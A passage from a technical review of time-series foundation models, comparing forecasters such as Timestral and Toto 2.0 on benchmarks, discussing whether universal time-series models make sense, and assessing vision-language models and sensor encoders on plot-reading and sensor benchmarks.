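Petralia and colleagues compared Timestral with other leading models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, a 2026 benchmark designed to avoid test data that models may have trained on. Lower scores are better on GIFT-Eval and TIME, which scale errors in the same way, while higher skill scores are better on fev-bench. The t0-gamma model is a newer member of the family that Meyer and colleagues described.

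| Model | Weights | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | TIME, MASE | fev-bench skill, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 209 million | 0.6575 | 0.4460 | 0.6262 | 39.5% |
| Timestral-123M | 123 million | 0.6589 | 0.4476 | 0.6277 | 39.2% |
| t0-gamma | 256 million | 0.6608 | 0.4520 | 0.6370 | 38.0% |
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.6668 | 0.4557 | 0.6398 | 37.8% |
| Timestral-28M | 28 million | 0.6780 | 0.4610 | 0.6382 | 37.3% |
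| Toto 2.0, largest | 2.5 billion | 0.6956 | 0.4759 | 0.6419 | 32.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 120 million | 0.6978 | 0.4854 | 0.6620 | 35.5% |
| Timestral-5M | 5 million | 0.7049 | 0.4789 | 0.6518 | 34.5% |

Timestral-209M came first on all three benchmarks, although its MASE on GIFT-Eval was only 0.5% lower than t0-gamma's. On IND-Eval, a set of 187 tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport, its error was about 7% lower than t0-gamma's. Mistral ran those tests itself, using the other developers' published models. Timestral also runs without a graphics processor. A one-day forecast from three weeks of readings at 15-minute intervals takes between 17 and 113 milliseconds on eight processor threads, depending on model size.

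A newer family, ci-proto, overtook Timestral on fev-bench in November 2026. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) describes five versions with 3.5 to 167 million weights, the largest of which had the best scores on that benchmark. The paper gives no results for GIFT-Eval or TIME. The ci-proto models still use attention between channels but process time with recurrent layers, which pass a summary of the past from each patch to the next. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the history rather than its square.

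Its developers tested this on household electricity use recorded every minute. The forecast period included a planned power cut, and the history contained only one earlier cut. The largest ci-proto model predicted the drop in use almost exactly, even when the earlier cut was two million minutes (3.8 years) in the past. But the developers had first fine-tuned the model on artificial series with similar rare, flagged events, so its advantage over the other models does not come from the recurrent layers alone.

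Leaderboard scores also depend on processing outside the network. The ci-proto software, for example, removes strong trends before forecasting, averages forecasts made from each series normally and upside down, and rounds the result if all past readings were whole numbers. TimesFM-3, t0-gamma and Timestral use some of the same steps.

### What carried over from language models

The best forecasting models are small compared with language models. Timestral-209M has about a third as many weights as Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in the experiments on reused weights. None of the leading models needed text pretraining, though starting from a language model's weights might still have sped up their training.

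Methods from language modelling have proved very useful for models pretrained on time series alone. Timestral's transformer uses a form of gated attention developed for large language models. Toto 2.0 was trained with a variant of Muon, an optimiser that Moonshot AI used for its Kimi K2 language model. More fundamentally, all these models learn as language models do, by predicting hidden parts of large amounts of unlabelled data. Attention over time, however, is optional, as ci-proto shows.

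Training on time series has produced better forecasters than training on text, as we would expect from LeCun's weak conclusion. The results fit his other views less well. He argues that automation needs models trained on real signals, but Timestral learned mostly from series that no sensor recorded. He also expects models that predict abstract representations to do better than those that predict every detail, but these forecasters all predict the readings themselves.

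### Forecasting and diagnosis

A forecasting model can predict a signal well without identifying its cause. Given an ECG with an irregular rhythm, it may correctly predict more irregular beats with a wide range of possible timings. But a doctor needs to know which disorder the patient has, and two disorders can produce similar ECGs over the next few seconds.

An unusually large forecast error can serve as an alarm, but it shows only that something unexpected happened. A damaged bearing that vibrates the same way all day might not set off the alarm, because its readings are easy to predict. Timestral also receives no units or sampling rate, which a diagnosis may require, and it outputs only quantiles, with no labels or reasons. Petralia and colleagues suggest using its internal vectors for classification and anomaly detection, but leave this to future work.

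*Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a series that drops to zero and stays there. In data from an industrial battery, this probably means that a sensor has become disconnected, but in a shop's sales data it means that the shop has closed for the night. A model given only the readings can't tell which has happened.

### Is a universal time-series model a category error?

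Dai, Cai and colleagues see this ambiguity as a reason to reject universal time-series models. They argue that time series are a container for data, not a modality like images or language. Images share rules about which changes preserve meaning. For example, a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left of the photograph. Time series have no such common rules. Doubling all of a share's prices leaves its percentage returns unchanged, but doubling the voltages in an ECG may change the diagnosis. They conclude that a model of all time series has no shared structure to learn, and that the data it needs could grow exponentially with the length of the series and the number of channels.

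The conclusion doesn't follow, because series can share statistical properties, such as smoothness and daily cycles, without sharing an exact rule. The exponential figure is also a worst case, which applies to functions with no useful structure. In support of their proof, Dai, Cai and colleagues point out that for any sequence of numbers, some physical system could generate it. Every sequence is therefore possible, but they aren't all equally likely, and the same is true of strings of letters.

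Their other argument is that short histories are ambiguous. They claim that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be a drifting share price or a machine approaching a target of 10, and that a universal model can only average the two futures. But the formula they give for the machine can't produce this sequence. If it goes from 1 to 2, its next values are 2.89, 3.68 and 4.38, because the steps shrink as it nears the target. Noisy readings could still make the two hard to tell apart, but a forecaster that predicts quantiles can then give a wide range, which is correct when both futures are possible.

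In forecasting, Toto 2.0 is good evidence against the objection. Its base models learned only from server metrics and artificial series, and the largest had about 30% less error than the seasonal naive forecast across GIFT-Eval's varied tasks. Dai, Cai and colleagues attribute some of universal models' success to test data that leaked into training, but Toto's pretraining data contained no public series.

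Dai, Cai and colleagues are right that no model can foresee an outside intervention from past readings alone. This also limits specialised models, including the ones they recommend instead for related fields such as electricity load and traffic. Chronos-2 and Timestral can take planned interventions as covariates. For unplanned ones, Dai, Cai and colleagues propose counting the steps a model takes to return to its earlier level of error after a sudden change. This count would be useful for industrial monitoring, and average benchmark scores don't reveal it.

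### When simple methods are enough

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) examines how much training data simpler methods need to catch up with foundation models. It compares three families of foundation models, used without further training, with ARIMA, exponential smoothing, the seasonal naive forecast and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On 16 of 30 datasets, the best foundation model beat the best simpler method however much data the simpler method had. On 6 datasets, a simpler method was ahead with 5% of the data or less, and on the other 8 it needed at least 20% to get ahead.

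Four of those six datasets are measurement streams: solar power, weather, river flow and wind power. So an engineer can't assume that a foundation model will perform best on sensor data. However, the models tested, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama, are older and weaker than the best current models.

The experiment is also a weaker test of how the amount of training data affects accuracy than its design suggests. Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing to at most the latest 200 training readings, and the naive forecast requires no training, so only XGBoost could benefit from more training data beyond that. The foundation models could use as much of the history before each forecast as their input limits allowed, even when the simpler methods had trained on only 2% of the data.

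Dai, Liu and colleagues compared the two sides more evenly on 23 tasks by giving both the same amount of history. For forecasts of 96 steps, the relative error of PatchTST, trained separately on each task, fell from 0.885 with 1,024 readings to 0.833 with 8,192. The foundation models had a lower average error at every history length, but the gap narrowed as the history grew.

Results differ on whether fine-tuning helps. Jerome and Simon found that LoRA rarely helped and increased the error on short series by up to 52%, whereas Laglil and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently improved forecasts. Dai, Liu and colleagues adapted TimesFM 2.5 to each task and reduced its average error by 15%. Jerome and Simon trained for at most 300 steps, each on a single stretch of data, which may explain their poor results.

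### Do larger models forecast better?

Dai, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to results from 21 published models. Let $R$ be the MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast, $N$ the number of weights in millions, $L$ the number of past readings and $H$ the horizon. With rounded coefficients, the formula is

$$\log R = 0.966+0.043\log H-0.362\log L-0.0018\log N\log L+0.0222(\log L)^2.$$

Model size has a small effect. With 2,048 past readings, doubling the number of weights lowers the predicted error by about 1%, and going from 4 million to 2.5 billion lowers it by about 9%. Toto 2.0's actual error on GIFT-Eval fell by 8% over that range. A model with 100 million weights gains about as much from having 4,096 past readings instead of 512. Beyond roughly 4,200 readings, the formula predicts no gain from more history. That many readings cover almost six months of hourly load but only about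 eight seconds of an ECG at 500 readings a second.

They refitted the formula without Toto 2.0 and used it to predict the errors of the five Toto 2.0 models. Averaged over horizons, the predictions were off by 1.1% with 2,048 past readings and 1.5% with 4,096. For individual combinations of model size, number of past readings and horizon, they were off by 11.5% on average, which is more than the total predicted effect of model size.

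Differences between model families can easily outweigh differences in size. Timestral-5M had about the same MASE on GIFT-Eval as the 313-million-weight version of Toto 2.0, and it beat every version of Toto 2.0 on fev-bench. The formula can't account for this because it leaves out the training data and method.

Two of the researchers, Xilin Dai and Qiang Xu, also co-wrote the category-error paper. Their recommendation here to pretrain larger models is compatible with that paper's position, because a larger model can have a lower average error and still fail to distinguish a disconnected sensor from a closed shop.

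### Rankings depend on the series

Chronos-2 beats the largest Toto 2.0 model on fev-bench but loses to it on TIME. Even on a single benchmark, the ranking can depend on the error metric. On GIFT-Eval, Falcon-2.0 has a slightly lower MASE than TimesFM-3 but a worse CRPS than Chronos-2.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, studied these differences by changing one property of a benchmark series at a time. They might make a trend steeper, for example, or strengthen the delayed effect of one channel on another. If $\Delta y$ is the resulting change in the true future and $\Delta\hat{y}$ the change in the forecast, their score is

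$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum(\Delta\hat{y}-\Delta y)^2}{\sum(\Delta y)^2}}.$$

A perfect response scores 0, and a forecast that doesn't change at all scores 1. This score can identify a model that has a low average error but doesn't use a relationship between two sensors.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven foundation models, not including Timestral, on eight such properties. TimesFM-3 had the lowest forecast error on at least five of the eight in every set of tests, but other models did better on some of the rest. When they chose a model by its results on one property, it forecast real series with that property better than the model at the top of the overall leaderboard.

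## Showing measurements to vision-language models as plots

Engineers and doctors usually read measurements from line plots. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can do the same. Software draws the plot, and the user asks a question about it. A plot takes far fewer tokens than the same measurements written as digits and needs no sensor encoder, but it leaves out some detail.

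### What the model receives

An image encoder, itself a pretrained network, turns the plot into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. *Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Its encoder cuts a plot of 736 by 320 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, 46 across and 20 down. It then merges each two-by-two block of squares into one token, giving 23 × 10 = 230 tokens. A plot of this size takes 230 tokens whether it shows 50 readings or 50,000. Writing one lead of a ten-second ECG as digits would take about 20,000 tokens.

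The saving comes with a loss of precision. If the ECG fills the whole width, each column of pixels covers 13.6 milliseconds, or about seven readings. The line shows the highest and lowest of the seven but not their order. On a vertical axis from −1 to 2 millivolts, each pixel covers about 9 microvolts, compared with 2 for each bin in the earlier example.

A single bad reading can make this much worse. Suppose the load on a small grid varies between 50 and 58 megawatts each day. If the axis covers just that range, the daily cycle is 320 pixels high. If a faulty meter reports 800 megawatts once and the axis stretches to include it, the same cycle shrinks to about three pixels.

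Axis labels preserve absolute values, which many other input methods discard, but they can also influence answers that shouldn't depend on those values. Zisling and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on plots and tested it on 2,020 questions whose answers don't depend on scale. Although the line kept the same shape each time, the model answered 52.7% correctly with the original readings, 58.2% when all readings were divided by ten, and 48.9% when a constant was added to them.

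*TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) plotted the same series at five resolutions from 10 to 400 pixels per inch, and the models did best at 100. Very low resolution hurt performance less when the prompt also included the series as numbers.

### Many channels in one picture

Plotting several channels requires overlaying them, stacking them in one image or giving each its own image. Stacking twelve ECG leads in an image 320 pixels high leaves each lead less than 27 pixels of height. Twelve separate plots keep the detail but take 2,760 tokens. That is manageable, but server monitoring can involve thousands of channels, and 2,283 separate plots would take about 525,000 tokens.

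Datadog, which developed the forecasting model Toto 2.0, met this problem when it built a benchmark from its own server metrics. *Introducing ARFBench*, by Abou-Amal, Cohen and colleagues, reports that they often could not plot a series without repeating colours or hiding some channels behind others. The benchmark has 38 questions that ask which of three named channels behaved abnormally. GPT-5 answered 31.6% of them correctly from plots and 47.4% from digits. Always choosing the most common type of answer would have scored 36.8%. The gap between plots and digits is only six answers, but it is consistent with the plotting problem.

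### Digits against plots on the same questions

TSRBench has 4,125 multiple-choice questions about time series from 14 fields. They test perception (such as recognising a trend), reasoning (such as working out which channel drives another), prediction and decision-making. Yu and colleagues gave several models the same questions with the series as digits, as a plot, or as both. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest overall score.

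| GPT-5's input | Perception | Reasoning | Prediction | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 70.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| Plot | 78.0% | 52.4% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Both | 76.7% | 58.1% | 51.2% | 55.6% |

Plots worked better than digits for recognising shapes but worse for reasoning. The largest difference was on questions about cause and effect between channels, where GPT-5 scored 55.3% with digits and 37.0% with plots. Its overall score was almost no higher with both inputs than with digits alone.

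Yu and colleagues also found that digits and plots led to correct answers on different questions. They conclude that the two inputs complement each other but that current models fail to combine them. Some of that difference could be luck. If a model knew half the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, two runs with identical input would each score 62.5% on average, yet about 72% of the questions would be right in at least one run. Comparing the results with repeated runs on the same input would show how much of the difference is due to the format.

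Larger models generally did better on perception and reasoning but not on prediction. Yu and colleagues also added calculated statistics, such as averages, trends and outliers, to the prompts of three OpenAI models. This raised the models' overall scores by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, so misreading the series can't be the only reason for their errors.

The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI has since released several newer models, including the GPT-5.6 Sol used in the 2026 forecasting test with digits. These scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

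Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTiSA*, separate reading values from recognising shapes more clearly. Their tests asked models to locate the highest and lowest readings, to match a description to a local pattern, and to recognise the pattern of a whole series. These are the scores for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| GPT-4o's input | Highest and lowest readings | Local patterns | Whole series |
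|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 47.4% | 47.6% | 95.0% |
| Plot | not tested | 72.2% | 96.7% |
| Plot and numbered digits | 54.2% | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| Plot and a picture of a number table | 2.4% | 65.4% | 95.0% |

The plot alone was best for local patterns, and adding digits made GPT-4o worse at them. A picture of the numbers was almost useless for finding the extremes. Ding and colleagues nevertheless chose that format for their own model, LLaTiSA, which they fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B located both extremes in 2.0% of cases before this training, and LLaTiSA did so in 86.8%. LLaTiSA also reached 75.6% on local patterns. Its training included many examples of finding extremes in artificial series, while the test used real ones. So the picture did contain the numbers in a usable form, but the model had to be trained to read them.

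### Questions from real software incidents

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Datadog benchmark in full. It has 750 multiple-choice questions about 142 time series from 63 incidents in the company's own systems in March 2025. The series contain 5.38 million readings in total. Half have more than ten channels, and the largest has 2,283.

The questions have three levels of difficulty. At the first, a model must only determine whether there is an anomaly. At the second, it must identify the anomaly's type, size, start or end, or the channels involved. At the third, it receives two series and must determine whether their anomalies are related, or which came first. A vision-language model proposed most of the answers using the engineers' chat messages from the incident, and the researchers then checked and corrected every question. The models under test received a plot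 and a short description of what it showed, but not the messages.

The table gives accuracy and an F1 score averaged over the types of answer. F1 penalises a model that keeps choosing the common answers.

| Source of the answers | Model released | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two monitoring experts | – | 72.7% | 64.6% |
| Two other time-series researchers | – | 69.7% | 60.7% |
| Datadog's hybrid model | April 2026 | 63.9% | 48.9% |
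| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 62.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 58.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 with digits instead of plots | August 2025 | 56.4% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 54.8% | 46.7% |
| Most common answer to each kind of question | – | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 with the description only | August 2025 | 32.9% | 22.3% |
| Random choice | – | 24.5% | 22.5% |

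GPT-5 did much better than chance, but 45.1% is a harder baseline to beat than chance. The easiest questions provide little evidence, because GPT-5 scored 82.0% on them with the plot and 82.9% without it, and would have scored 84.7% by always choosing the most common answer. The plot clearly helped on the harder questions, raising GPT-5's accuracy from 21.6% to 55.9% at the second level and from 26.7% to 62.5% at the third.

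The comparison between plots and digits is less fair here than in TSRBench. When a series was too long for GPT-5's input, Xie and colleagues cut a section from the middle, up to 70% of the readings. Plots could lose detail too, but they always covered the whole period.

In late April 2026, the most recent general models on Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three scored below GPT-5, though the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 was well within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 percentage points either way for each score.

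### How close the models are to experts

The gap between GPT-5 and the experts is smaller than it appears in the table, because GPT-5's 62.7% is for the whole benchmark, while the people answered only a random sample of 188 questions. GPT-5 got 58 of those wrong, so it scored about 69% on the sample. That is about the same as the two researchers who did not specialise in monitoring, and less than four points below the experts.

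The experts and the models also made different mistakes. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 questions that both experts got wrong. The experts tended to misread fine details or the instructions, perhaps because the task was tedious. The models more often lacked knowledge of the systems or gave inconsistent answers.

Xie and colleagues calculated that an ideal judge, given one answer from an expert and one from a model, would score 87.2% by choosing the right answer whenever either was right. They call this a new superhuman frontier. They name GPT-5 as the model in one passage and their hybrid in another. The 87.2% is an upper limit, since an engineer with two conflicting answers would have to work out which to trust.

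It also doesn't show that working with a model helps an expert more than working with a colleague. At least one of the two experts was right on 165 of the 188 questions, so always picking the better of their two answers would have given 87.8% accuracy. The model's practical advantage is that it is quicker and cheaper to ask than a second expert.

### Combining a plot with a forecasting model

Datadog's hybrid connects an earlier version of Toto to Qwen3-VL-32B, so the language model receives the readings as well as the plot. Toto turns each channel into a series of vectors. A small network condenses these along the time axis, and another converts the result into the format the language model uses. The input therefore grows with the number of channels but not with the length of the recording.

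Xie and colleagues trained the hybrid in three stages. The first used 12,000 questions about artificial series and left the model unable to finish most of its answers. The second used 395 examples based on real incidents and brought accuracy to 48.4%, below the 52.8% of the original Qwen3-VL-32B. The third used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and raised accuracy to 63.9%.

Qwen3-VL-32B without Toto reached 56.9% after training, and Toto connected to a text-only language model reached 48.8%, so the hybrid needed both the plot and the readings to do as well as it did. But the seven-point gain over Qwen3-VL-32B can't all be credited to Toto, because the two were trained and prompted differently. The version without Toto went through only the reinforcement learning, which worked best for it, and the hybrid's prompts gave extra details such as the time between readings.

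The hybrid was best on the questions about which channels were abnormal, where plots are weakest. It scored 47.4%, the same as GPT-5 given the measurements as digits. It did badly on start times, scoring 26.8% to GPT-5.4's 63.6%. Condensing each channel over time may have removed some necessary detail, although the hybrid did much better on end times, at 59.4%.

### Medical, financial and weather data

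*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of such benchmarks. A language model receives a dataset and a description of the exam, and writes short programs that pick a series, generate a question about it and calculate the answer. The system then checks that the programs run, uses another model to review them, and discards those whose questions GPT-4o-mini answers better than the stronger GPT-4o.

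The resulting exam has 857 questions, with an average of four options each, based on three medical datasets, share prices and weather records. Six models answered the questions using plots of the data. GPT-5 averaged 51.5% accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, averaged 51.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Data | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| ECG, MIT-BIH dataset | 53.3% | 61.4% |
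| ECG, PTB-XL dataset | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Hospital monitors | 42.4% | 40.0% |
| Share prices | 61.7% | 62.4% |
| Weather | 54.7% | 45.3% |

On PTB-XL, the much smaller Gemma 3 27B did better than either, at 51.7%, although that lead amounts to only about ten questions.

These scores probably understate how well the models read plots. Gwiazda and colleagues drew the plots at 50 dots per inch, and Yu and colleagues found worse results at that resolution than at 100. Some answers also depend on rules that the questions don't state. One question asks whether a share price shows "strong momentum", which the program decides with a weighted formula and a cut-off of 0.7. A model could therefore read the plot perfectly and still choose the wrong option.

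Gwiazda and colleagues also used the system to make training data. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 2,000 questions about ECGs and tested it on ECG questions from another benchmark. Accuracy rose from 21.8% to 47.0%. Training on finance and weather questions instead raised it to 39.7%, so most of the gain came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. When only answers in the right format were counted, the original model scored 34.6%, no better than guessing. The ECG-trained version scored 49.7%, and the version trained on finance and weather scored 42.3%.

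### Adding a delay embedding to the plot

In October 2026, Zisling and colleagues proposed giving the model a second picture of the same series, showing its delay embedding, which represents the series by its overlapping windows. If two windows look alike, the system that produced them was probably in a similar state both times. The copying algorithm that Zhang and Gilpin tested on forecasts also compares such windows.

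For a series $x_0,\dots,x_{m-1}$, the software takes $W$ windows of $\ell$ readings and places them side by side as the columns of an image. Column $c$ starts at reading

$$p_c=\operatorname{round}\left(c\,\frac{m-\ell}{W-1}\right).$$

Take the eight readings 10, 14, 10, 6, 10, 14, 10, 6, with $\ell=4$ and $W=5$. The windows start at readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The software then rescales the image so that the lowest value, 6, becomes 0 and the highest, 14, becomes 1:

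| | Window 0 | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second reading | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third reading | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth reading | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Equal values lie along diagonals that rise to the right, so a repeating signal appears as diagonal stripes. Windows 0 and 4 are identical because they are one full cycle apart. Doubling every reading and adding 5 would make the series begin 25, 33, 25, 17 but leave the table unchanged. The image therefore shows the pattern over time but not the scale, so faint noise around a constant value looks as strong as a large swing. Telling them apart requires the line plot.

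The actual images have 256 windows, each stretched or squeezed to 256 values. The image model DINOv3 turns each image into 64 tokens, which are added to the plot's 230. Zisling and colleagues first trained the connection between DINOv3 and Qwen3-VL-8B on descriptions of series, then fine-tuned the language model with LoRA on about 183,000 examples. Nearly all the series were artificial.

The model scored 53.2% on TSRBench with both views, while the plot-only version scored 45.2% (the paper's abstract gives 44.5%). Zisling and colleagues also trained versions that sent the same view through both encoders, to check that the gain did not come just from having a second encoder.

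| Input | All questions | Event prediction | All except event prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot and delay embedding | 53.2% | 84.2% | about 50% |
| Plot only | 45.2% | 21.7% | about 47% |
| Plot twice | 44.8% | 28.6% | about 46% |
| Delay embedding twice | 42.6% | 15.8% | about 45% |
| Delay embedding only | 40.5% | 20.3% | about 42% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. Those scores imply that about 360 of the 4,125 questions are about event prediction. That one task accounts for roughly two-thirds of the eight-point gain.

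The event-prediction scores look odd. The training questions for this task have two possible answers. If the test questions do too, guessing would score about 50%, and a model scoring near 20% usually chose the wrong answer. The scores of 84.2% and 15.8% also add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always gave one answer and the other model always gave the opposite. In that case, the two-view model may have learned only which answer is more common. Checking the individual answers would show whether each model always gave the same one.

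Results on other benchmarks also suggest a smaller benefit. On TSExam, a set of 746 questions about basic patterns, the version with one plot and the version with both views both scored 89.9%. When Zisling and colleagues replaced the delay embedding with a picture of the signal's frequencies, the model did about as well on the other benchmarks but scored only 46.7% on TSRBench. The second view may well help with some kinds of reasoning, but a gain of about three points is a safer estimate than eight.

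The two-view model's overall score is close to the 52.4% that GPT-5, a far larger model, gets from plots. However, Zisling and colleagues matched their training tasks and question formats to TSRBench's, without using its questions, and GPT-5 had no such preparation.

### How much comes from language pretraining

None of these studies compared a vision-language model with a copy that had no language pretraining, so it is unclear how much of the models' performance came from training on text and how much came from training on images, including charts.

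Text pretraining is the obvious source of the ability to understand the question and use a written description. On ARFBench, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 56.3% when Xie and colleagues left out the description of what the series measured. The older GPT-4o scored slightly higher without the description (49.3%) than with it (47.2%).

The ability to recognise shapes probably comes more from images than from text. In the classification tests with TiViT, an image model trained without captions did almost as well as one trained with them. Zisling and colleagues' plot-only model is further evidence of this. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's perception score on TSRBench from 58.3% to 87.4% with the image encoder frozen, so the encoder's vectors must already have contained much of the necessary information, which the language model had to learn to use. A different network might have learned to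 use it equally well from the same examples.

Researchers could test whether language pretraining helps by keeping the image encoder and replacing the language model with a randomly initialised network. They could give this network a code for each type of question so that it would not have to learn English. ARFBench would suit this test because it has only eight question types, but its few hundred real training examples would not be enough. If the random network matched the language model on questions about shapes and start times but did worse when a description mattered, language pretraining would be helping with the context and not with the signal.

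For now, the results count against LeCun's remark that language models are "completely useless" for real signals, if "language models" includes models that accept images. Given plots of real server data, GPT-5 scored almost 18 points higher on ARFBench than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. The results are weaker evidence against his view that text is a poor source of the skills needed to handle such signals, because these models were trained on far more than text.

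## Sensor encoders connected to language models

A sensor encoder takes readings as input instead of a plot of them, as Toto does in Datadog's hybrid. Developers connect such encoders to text in two main ways. Contrastive alignment trains the encoder so that the vector for a recording is close to the vector for its written description. Fusion passes the encoder's vectors into a language model, which answers questions about the signal.

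### Matching recordings with descriptions

Contrastive alignment needs many recordings, each with a description. For a batch of $N$ pairs, a sensor encoder turns recording $i$ into a vector $s_i$, and a text encoder turns its description into a vector $v_i$. In its usual form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(s_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(s_i,v_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(s_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(s_j,v_i)/\tau}}\right],$$

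where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right description for a recording, and the second is the probability of picking the right recording for a description. Suppose there are two descriptions and $\tau$ is 0.01. If the right one has a similarity of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.79, the first probability is 73%. If the wrong one drops to 0.75, it rises to 99%.

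A trained model can then classify recordings without further training. The user writes a sentence for each possible label, such as "the person was running", and the model picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the recording's vector.

Developers often add a captioning loss, in which a decoder writes the description one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}=-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

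This is the ordinary language-model loss with the recording $x$ as an extra input.

### SensorLM

*SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) applied both losses to 59.7 million hours of data from over 103,000 users of Fitbit and Pixel watches. The model's input is a table of 26 quantities, such as heart rate, step count and skin temperature, for each of the 1,440 minutes in a day. It does not include raw waveforms, because keeping them would have taken too much storage and battery power.

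The days of sensor data had no written descriptions, so software filled in templates to make three kinds of caption. Statistical captions give the mean, extremes and standard deviation of each quantity. Structural captions report trends and spikes, such as a falling heart rate between minutes 680 and 960. Semantic captions list activities, sleep and moods that users logged, with their times. The main model learned from the structural and semantic captions.

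Without a trained classifier, SensorLM distinguished among 20 activities with an AUROC of 0.84. On average, it recognised 31% of the examples of each activity, compared with 5% for guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which received the same days of data as tables of ten-minute averages, did about as well as guessing. With 50 labelled examples per activity, a classifier trained on SensorLM's frozen encoder reached an AUROC of 0.88.

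These results are only loosely zero-shot, because the semantic captions had already named similar activities during pretraining. The versions that Zhang and colleagues trained with other captions show how much this matters. All scores are AUROC, and those in the last two columns come from a classifier trained on the full labelled dataset.

| Captions used in pretraining | Activity, zero-shot | Activity, trained classifier | Anxiety, trained classifier |
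|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Structural | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Statistical and structural | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Semantic | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Structural and semantic | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| None (best self-supervised method) | – | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Without the activity names in the captions, zero-shot recognition was no better than chance. Captions calculated from the signal alone still raised the trained classifier's score from 0.72 to as much as 0.79, so the encoder learned something from them, but the activity names added far more. The main model had little or no advantage on anxiety and hypertension, neither of which the captions mentioned. On hypertension it scored 0.60, against 0.58 for the best method without captions.

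In another experiment, the researchers left nine activities out of pretraining. The model could still recognise them to some extent, and did best on those that resembled an activity it had been pretrained on, as snowboarding resembles skiing.

Performance rose with scale, though not indefinitely. Training the 114-million-weight encoder for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 raised its zero-shot AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75. The main model was trained for 50,000 steps. For some models, returns diminished beyond 12 million hours of data. The largest encoder, with 1.27 billion weights, did worse than smaller ones when training was short.

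SensorLM's results show what captions can teach a sensor encoder, but they are not evidence about language pretraining. *OpenTSLM* (Langer, Kaar and colleagues, 2025) points out that SensorLM's text encoder and decoder were new networks, not an adapted language model.

### SLIP and varying sensors

SensorLM accepts only a fixed table of 26 quantities per minute. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (Chen, Pillai and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SLIP, which accepts different sensors, numbers of channels and sampling rates. SLIP also starts from a pretrained language model, the small Gemma 3 270M. Gemma's first 12 layers encode the captions, and its last six, with added connections to the sensor encoder, generate them.

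SLIP handles different sampling rates by changing the patch size. It learns input weights for patches of 16 readings and interpolates them for any other size. Patches of 16 turn a 30-second brain recording (EEG) of 3,000 readings into 188 vectors, from which a classifier identifies the sleep stage with 83.0% accuracy. Patches of 300 give only ten vectors, and accuracy falls to 72.2%. Resampling the EEG to five readings a second also gives ten vectors but lowers accuracy to 66.2%, because it removes all the faster brain rhythms. Larger patches and resampling were about equally accurate when they gave 47 or more vectors.

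Chen and colleagues trained SLIP on about 600,000 captioned recordings, nearly half of them health data. They then froze the encoder and trained linear classifiers on 11 other datasets. SLIP averaged 77.1%, compared with 76.2% for PatchTST trained separately on each task. The two largest medical datasets, PTB-XL (ECGs in five diagnostic categories) and a set of EEGs from five sleep stages, are a harder test.

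| Model | Training before the task | ECG | Sleep EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | None | 75.9% | 84.3% |
| Moment | Time series | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| NormWear | Sensor data | 69.2% | 82.6% |
| Chronos-2 | Time series | 61.3% | 82.5% |
| SensorLM, retrained on SLIP's data | Sensor data and captions | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| SLIP | Sensor data and captions | 70.8% | 82.0% |
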